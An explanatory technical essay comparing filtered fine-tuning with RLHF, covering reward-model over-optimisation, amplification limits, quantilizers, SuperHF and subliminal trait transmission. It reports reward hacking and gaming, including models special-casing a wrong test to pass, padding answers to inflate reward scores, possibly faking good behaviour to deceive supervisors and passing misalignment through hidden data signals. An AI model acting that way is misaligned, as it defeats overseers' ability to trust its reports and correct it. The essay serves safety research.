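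Jin's method adjusts GRPO's advantages according to how unlikely each answer was compared with the other answers to the same prompt. On the coin puzzles, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's average number of distinct correct answers in 128 attempts from 5.4 to 6.0, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.7%. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it found 4.2 distinct answers per puzzle, compared with 3.2 for F-GRPO, a method that gives less weight to easy problems. F-GRPO was more accurate, at 35.5% against 33.5%.

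Song and colleagues gave a bonus for final answers that the model had rarely produced before. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results, perhaps because it led the model to return to answers already known to be wrong. A version that also penalised frequent answers did better than GRPO on nearly all their tests, averaged over three runs, but it lowered pass@1 early in training for one of the two models.

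A simple remedy in filtered fine-tuning is to remove duplicates, as RFT does by keeping one solution per distinct list of equations. If the samples contain both C and D, keeping one copy of each makes the target ratio 1 to 1. Like any method that favours rare correct answers, removing duplicates also gives more weight to rare solutions that reach the right result through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

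## Errors in the score and the safety arguments

A check of the final answer can pass faulty reasoning because it measures only part of what the developer wants. Human ratings and reward models have gaps too. Training on an imperfect score usually improves answers at first, because score and quality mostly rise together. Later, the score may keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues saw this in AlpacaFarm when people judged the answers. The safety argument for score-guided fine-tuning is that models trained this way exploit such gaps less than models trained with RLHF.

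### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because every point on a curve needs many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a model stand in for people:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality.
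2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the answers of a GPT-3 model against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised model from the starting model, and set the starting gold score to 0. The gold scores then followed two formulas:

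best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β have different values for each method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 148. The gain falls to zero at 16 nats, or about n = 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

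Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results well at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

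Random noise in the proxy explains part of this gap. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, choosing high scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happens to be high. When the noise varies as much as the quality, and both follow bell curves, only half of any rise in the score reflects a rise in quality. Quality still rises, though, so this noise can't produce the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better across the lengths in the proxy's training data, but not at the much greater lengths that optimisation reaches.

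These results come from GPT-3 models and one set of prompts. The gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models able to manipulate their scorer deliberately, which they thought the tested models could not do.

### What "more KL" meant

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to over-optimise. This doesn't mean that it exploited the proxy more, because KL divergence counts every change in the model's output, including changes of wording that affect neither score. KL divergence also grows differently under the two methods. For best-of-n, it rises roughly with the logarithm of n. For PPO without a penalty, it rose roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step started from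 the model the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores but later reached a higher gold peak. The experiment gives little support to the idea that reinforcement learning is inherently more prone to over-optimisation. It also doesn't test filtered fine-tuning, because best-of-n changed no parameters.

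Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so neither of Gao's two shapes is clearly better for these data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the result depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and aims to supply more accurate laws.

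### Retraining the reward model

Developers can limit over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons on the current model's answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the gains add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round gives.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining the reward model can fail to correct its errors. Developers retrain it on answers written by the language model, so the language model's present behaviour affects its future scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, producing more such answers should lead retraining to correct the error and lower future rewards. An update that accounted for this effect would discourage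 those answers, but the ordinary policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed. The language model therefore keeps exploiting the error, and Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce it. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

Adding the missing effect to the update as a penalty gave better-aligned answers than ordinary iterative RLHF in tests with Llama 3.2 1B. The analysis covers only policy gradients, but filtered fine-tuning with a retrained reward model could have the same problem, since it also ignores how the selected answers will affect later scores.

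### The argument for score-guided fine-tuning

The safety argument combines ideas from several sources:

1. The selected answers exist before training, so a developer can inspect them and remove bad ones.
2. Choosing among a limited number of answers applies limited selection pressure, so a rare exploit can't become common.
3. Training on selected text keeps the model close to a conditioned predictor, meaning one that predicts what a high-scoring text would look like.
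4. Reinforcement learning on outcomes instead rewards any strategy that works, including deceiving the scorer.

If all four are true, a flawed score should do less damage in score-guided fine-tuning than in RLHF. *SuperHF*, a Stanford course project by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, makes part of this argument. They wanted to combine the "safety and stability" of supervised training with a reward model. The risks they list for reinforcement learning include exploitation of the reward model and more capable models faking good behaviour to deceive their supervisors.

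The fourth claim alone doesn't distinguish the two families. A filter keeps any answer that scores high enough, whatever strategy produced it. If a program passes its tests by recognising the test inputs, a filter that uses those tests adds it to the training data. The argument therefore depends on inspection, limited pressure and closeness to a predictor.

### How much one round can amplify an exploit

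Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. It can return an answer y only if y appears among the n samples. Each sample has probability π₀(y | x) of being y, so the chance that y appears at all is at most n π₀(y | x). The same limit holds for any group of answers, such as all those that exploit a particular flaw.

Suppose 0.01% of a model's answers exploit a flaw, and the developer trains on best-of-16 samples. The table assumes that every round reproduces the selected distribution exactly. The last column gives the result if the scorer always scores an answer with the exploit higher than one without it.

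| Rounds of best-of-16 | Upper limit on exploits | Exploits, if they always win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 41% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% |

Selecting the best of 16 from answers that are already the best of 16 is the same as selecting the best of 256. Three rounds are the same as selecting the best of 4,096, and four the best of 65,536. One round therefore helps protect against a rare exploit, but a few more rounds remove that protection. With enough rounds, filtering optimises outcomes just as reinforcement learning does, and with a binary score and fresh samples at every step, the two can make the same update.

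A threshold filter has a different limit, making each kept answer 1/s times as likely, where s is the share of answers that pass. If the model passes a hard programming test once in 1,000 attempts, each passing answer can become 1,000 times as likely. The limit therefore protects least on hard problems, where exploits may be the only answers that pass.

RLHF with a KL penalty also limits how much the optimal policy can raise an output's probability relative to the reference model. The policy multiplies that probability by exp(r/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this factor can't exceed exp(1/β), because Z is at least 1. With β = 0.36 the limit is about 16, the same as for one round of best-of-16. The limit on optimization pressure therefore depends on the settings as well as the method. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which many developers now use with verifiers, has no such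 limit.

### Why a trained model can exceed the limit

The n-fold limit applies to the distribution of selected answers. A model trained on samples from that distribution can exceed the limit because it generalises from its training texts. If flattery helped answers win on many different prompts, the model might learn to flatter in general, including on prompts where it had almost never flattered before. The limit also does not cover prompts outside the training set. Repeated passes over a small set can make an exploit even more common if the set happens to contain several examples of it.

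The same distinction applies to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system that maximises its winnings on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top share q, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the score doesn't reflect harm at all.

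One round of exact threshold filtering produces a quantilizer, with the model's own answers as the base distribution. Best-of-16 and sampling from the top sixteenth both make any answer at most 16 times as likely, but best-of-16 stays closer to the base distribution, with a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats compared with 2.77. This guarantee is useful only when the base distribution is safe enough. If the model does something catastrophic once in a million answers, a 16-fold increase makes that once in 62,500, which may still be far too often. Fine-tuning weakens the guarantee because the trained model only approximates the quantilizer. A second round weakens it further because the score has already shaped the new base distribution.

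### SuperHF's test of a supervised replacement for PPO

Chatain and colleagues tested filtered fine-tuning on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They sampled several answers to a prompt, trained on the one a reward model scored highest, and repeated this 2,000 times. The reward rose steadily, but the model learned to pad its answers with pleasantries. When asked how tourists pay for things abroad, it gave a short answer followed by a long string of thanks, goodbyes and smiley faces. It also did worse on three alignment tests.

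| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.638 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.559 | 0.705 | 0.534 |
| PPO | 0.576 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

PPO did better on all three, but this doesn't show that it exploits a reward model less, because the researchers couldn't get PPO to work properly and its reward hardly changed. The result does show that filtered fine-tuning can over-optimise without reinforcement learning.

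Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, the full paper that followed, added a KL term and moved to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The new loss is

KL(selected answers‖model) + β KL(original model‖model).

The first term is the supervised loss on the best answer, apart from a constant. The second term keeps the model near the original, as Quark's penalty does.

The table compares the methods from the same instruction-tuned starting model, except in the first two rows, which cover a sweep of settings.

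| Measure | SuperHF | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the reward rose | 85.4% | 15.0% |
| Runs that diverged | None reported | 37% |
| Reward on new prompts | Higher | Lower |
| Calibration error (0.0081 before training) | 0.0050 | 0.0102 |
| Training time | About six times PPO's | – |

The two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds when each used its best settings. PPO's failures in the sweep therefore show only that it is harder to tune. Mukobi and colleagues measured reward with a second reward model, trained on comparisons for different prompts. The second model tended to agree with the first, so it would probably miss errors they shared.

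The SuperHF paper checked for exploitation of the reward model by measuring how similar the model's answers to different prompts were, since a model that finds one high-scoring reply may repeat it for other prompts. Without the KL term, SuperHF reached the highest rewards, but its answers became very similar. With a KL weight of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and similarity hardly rose. Both versions used the same supervised loss, so the protection came from the KL term.

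When training started from plain LLaMA, both SuperHF and PPO fell in GPT-4's rankings, which suggests that both had over-optimised. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, GPT-4 ranked SuperHF first among eight models, but in a direct comparison it preferred a FeedME-style model that the researchers had trained on the preferred answers in about 50,000 pairs.

SuperHF trains the same model both ways with the same reward model, but it measures exploitation only indirectly, through similarity and GPT-4's preferences. A direct test would use a score with a known flaw, train with both methods until they reach the same measured reward, and count how often each model exploits the flaw. Gauthier and colleagues' 2026 experiments compare two versions of RLHF, so they don't provide this test.

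### What inspection can catch

Developers could have caught the first SuperHF model's pleasantries by inspecting the selected answers, which contained them. If they had noticed the same farewell in many answers, they could have removed those examples or changed the reward model. FeedME involved more human inspection than most methods, since a person had rated every model-written sample it used. But a labeler who reads one answer at a time may still miss a phrase that is a problem only when it appears in thousands of answers.

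The size of a dataset also limits inspection. Tencent's filtered set for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* contained about a million answers, too many for people to read carefully. Developers of such sets have to rely on programs and other models, which make errors of their own. Developers can also store and inspect the answers used in reinforcement learning, but a new batch arrives at every step, and checking each one would slow training down. With a fixed dataset, they can finish checking before training starts, and the model can't affect which answers it is trained on next.

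### Reward hacking after clean filtering

Training on data that has passed inspection can also teach a model unwanted behaviour. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to special-case the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it produced hacks 28% of the time. They then removed all the hacks, using ten samples per problem, a language model as judge and a check by hand.

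The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only the remaining honest answers, in two ways. When the training examples kept the instruction that encouraged hacking, the model hacked less often. When the researchers removed the instruction from the examples, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

Half of the reasoning texts before those answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. A possible explanation is that, with the instruction removed, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked, which sometimes led it to hack new problems. Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

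The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation. They also don't think the effect is why today's leading models hack.

Ordinary filtered training reduced hacking, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering out hacks is useless. The danger comes from sampling with one prompt and training with another, as STaR does with its hints. The experiment also doesn't favour RLHF, since policy-gradient training with one score per answer reinforces the reasoning along with the final answer. It shows that a developer needs to inspect the reasoning and the prompts as well as the final answers.

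### Subliminal learning

Training data may sometimes give a model a trait that no reader could find in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that didn't fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers. The student's preference for owls rose substantially.

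The researchers repeated the experiment with a harmful trait. A teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned, but the student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and reading many examples by hand did not reveal them either.

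The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student began with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts.

Filtered fine-tuning can meet this condition. When a model trains on its own latest answers, it is both teacher and student, so it can't pick up a trait it doesn't already have. But RLoop and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* return to an earlier checkpoint and train it on answers from a later version trained with reinforcement learning. If that version had learned to exploit its score, the tendency might pass to the restarted model even if the filter removed every visible exploit. Neither project reports a test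 for this.

The finding appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that the mechanism is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes one mechanism, in which the student learns a direction in the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour towards the trait.

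*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions how general the effect is. LoRA's rank determines how many parameters it adds to the model. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 student mentioned wolves when asked about its preferences, after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

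| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks. It mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. This suggests that this kind of transmission is fragile, at least in the open models they tested. They couldn't check the OpenAI models for which Cloud and colleagues found reliable effects, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

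*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), however, cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different architectures, and suggests that earlier attempts failed partly because they used numbers. Inspection therefore remains useful for catching visible faults, but it can't guarantee that a teacher's other traits were not passed on.

### Staying close to a predictor

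The remaining claim comes from research that treats a pretrained language model as a predictor. Such a model estimates which text would appear in a given situation, and a developer can use it by describing a situation in which the text would be useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues for this approach but also describes its dangers. One danger is that the predicted text may itself be unsafe, and this risk grows as the requested text becomes less likely. If a developer asks for work that no human could plausibly have written, the model may predict what a powerful and possibly hostile AI would write.

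*Conditioning Predictive Models* doesn't treat FeedME as safer than reinforcement learning, even though keeping only high-scoring answers is a form of conditioning, which seems to support the safety argument. The paper regards training on answers chosen for high reward as essentially the same as making the reinforcement learning update directly. Pretraining text records what people wrote for their own reasons, whereas a filtered set depends on the model and the score, so training on it may not preserve the predictor. The paper also allows that RLHF may produce a conditioned predictor, because the optimum under a KL penalty is one.

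Even perfect prediction of text conditioned on a score does not determine what the model has inferred from that score. High ratings for helpfulness are consistent with text by either a helpful assistant or one pretending to be helpful. Both explanations predict the same selected answers, so neither filtering nor a policy gradient can distinguish them on the training prompts.

Score-conditioned training gives developers more control because they can request a moderate score instead of the highest one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares this with a quantilizer. It also warns that a careless user could request a score far higher than any the model has achieved, which could make the method more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

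The loss of diversity shows that trained models can depart from exact conditioning. Exact conditioning would preserve the relative probabilities of two equally good answers, but policy-gradient training without a KL penalty and filtered fine-tuning with a fresh batch at every step can both widen the gap between them. Using a supervised loss instead of a policy gradient is therefore not enough to keep a model close to a conditioned predictor.
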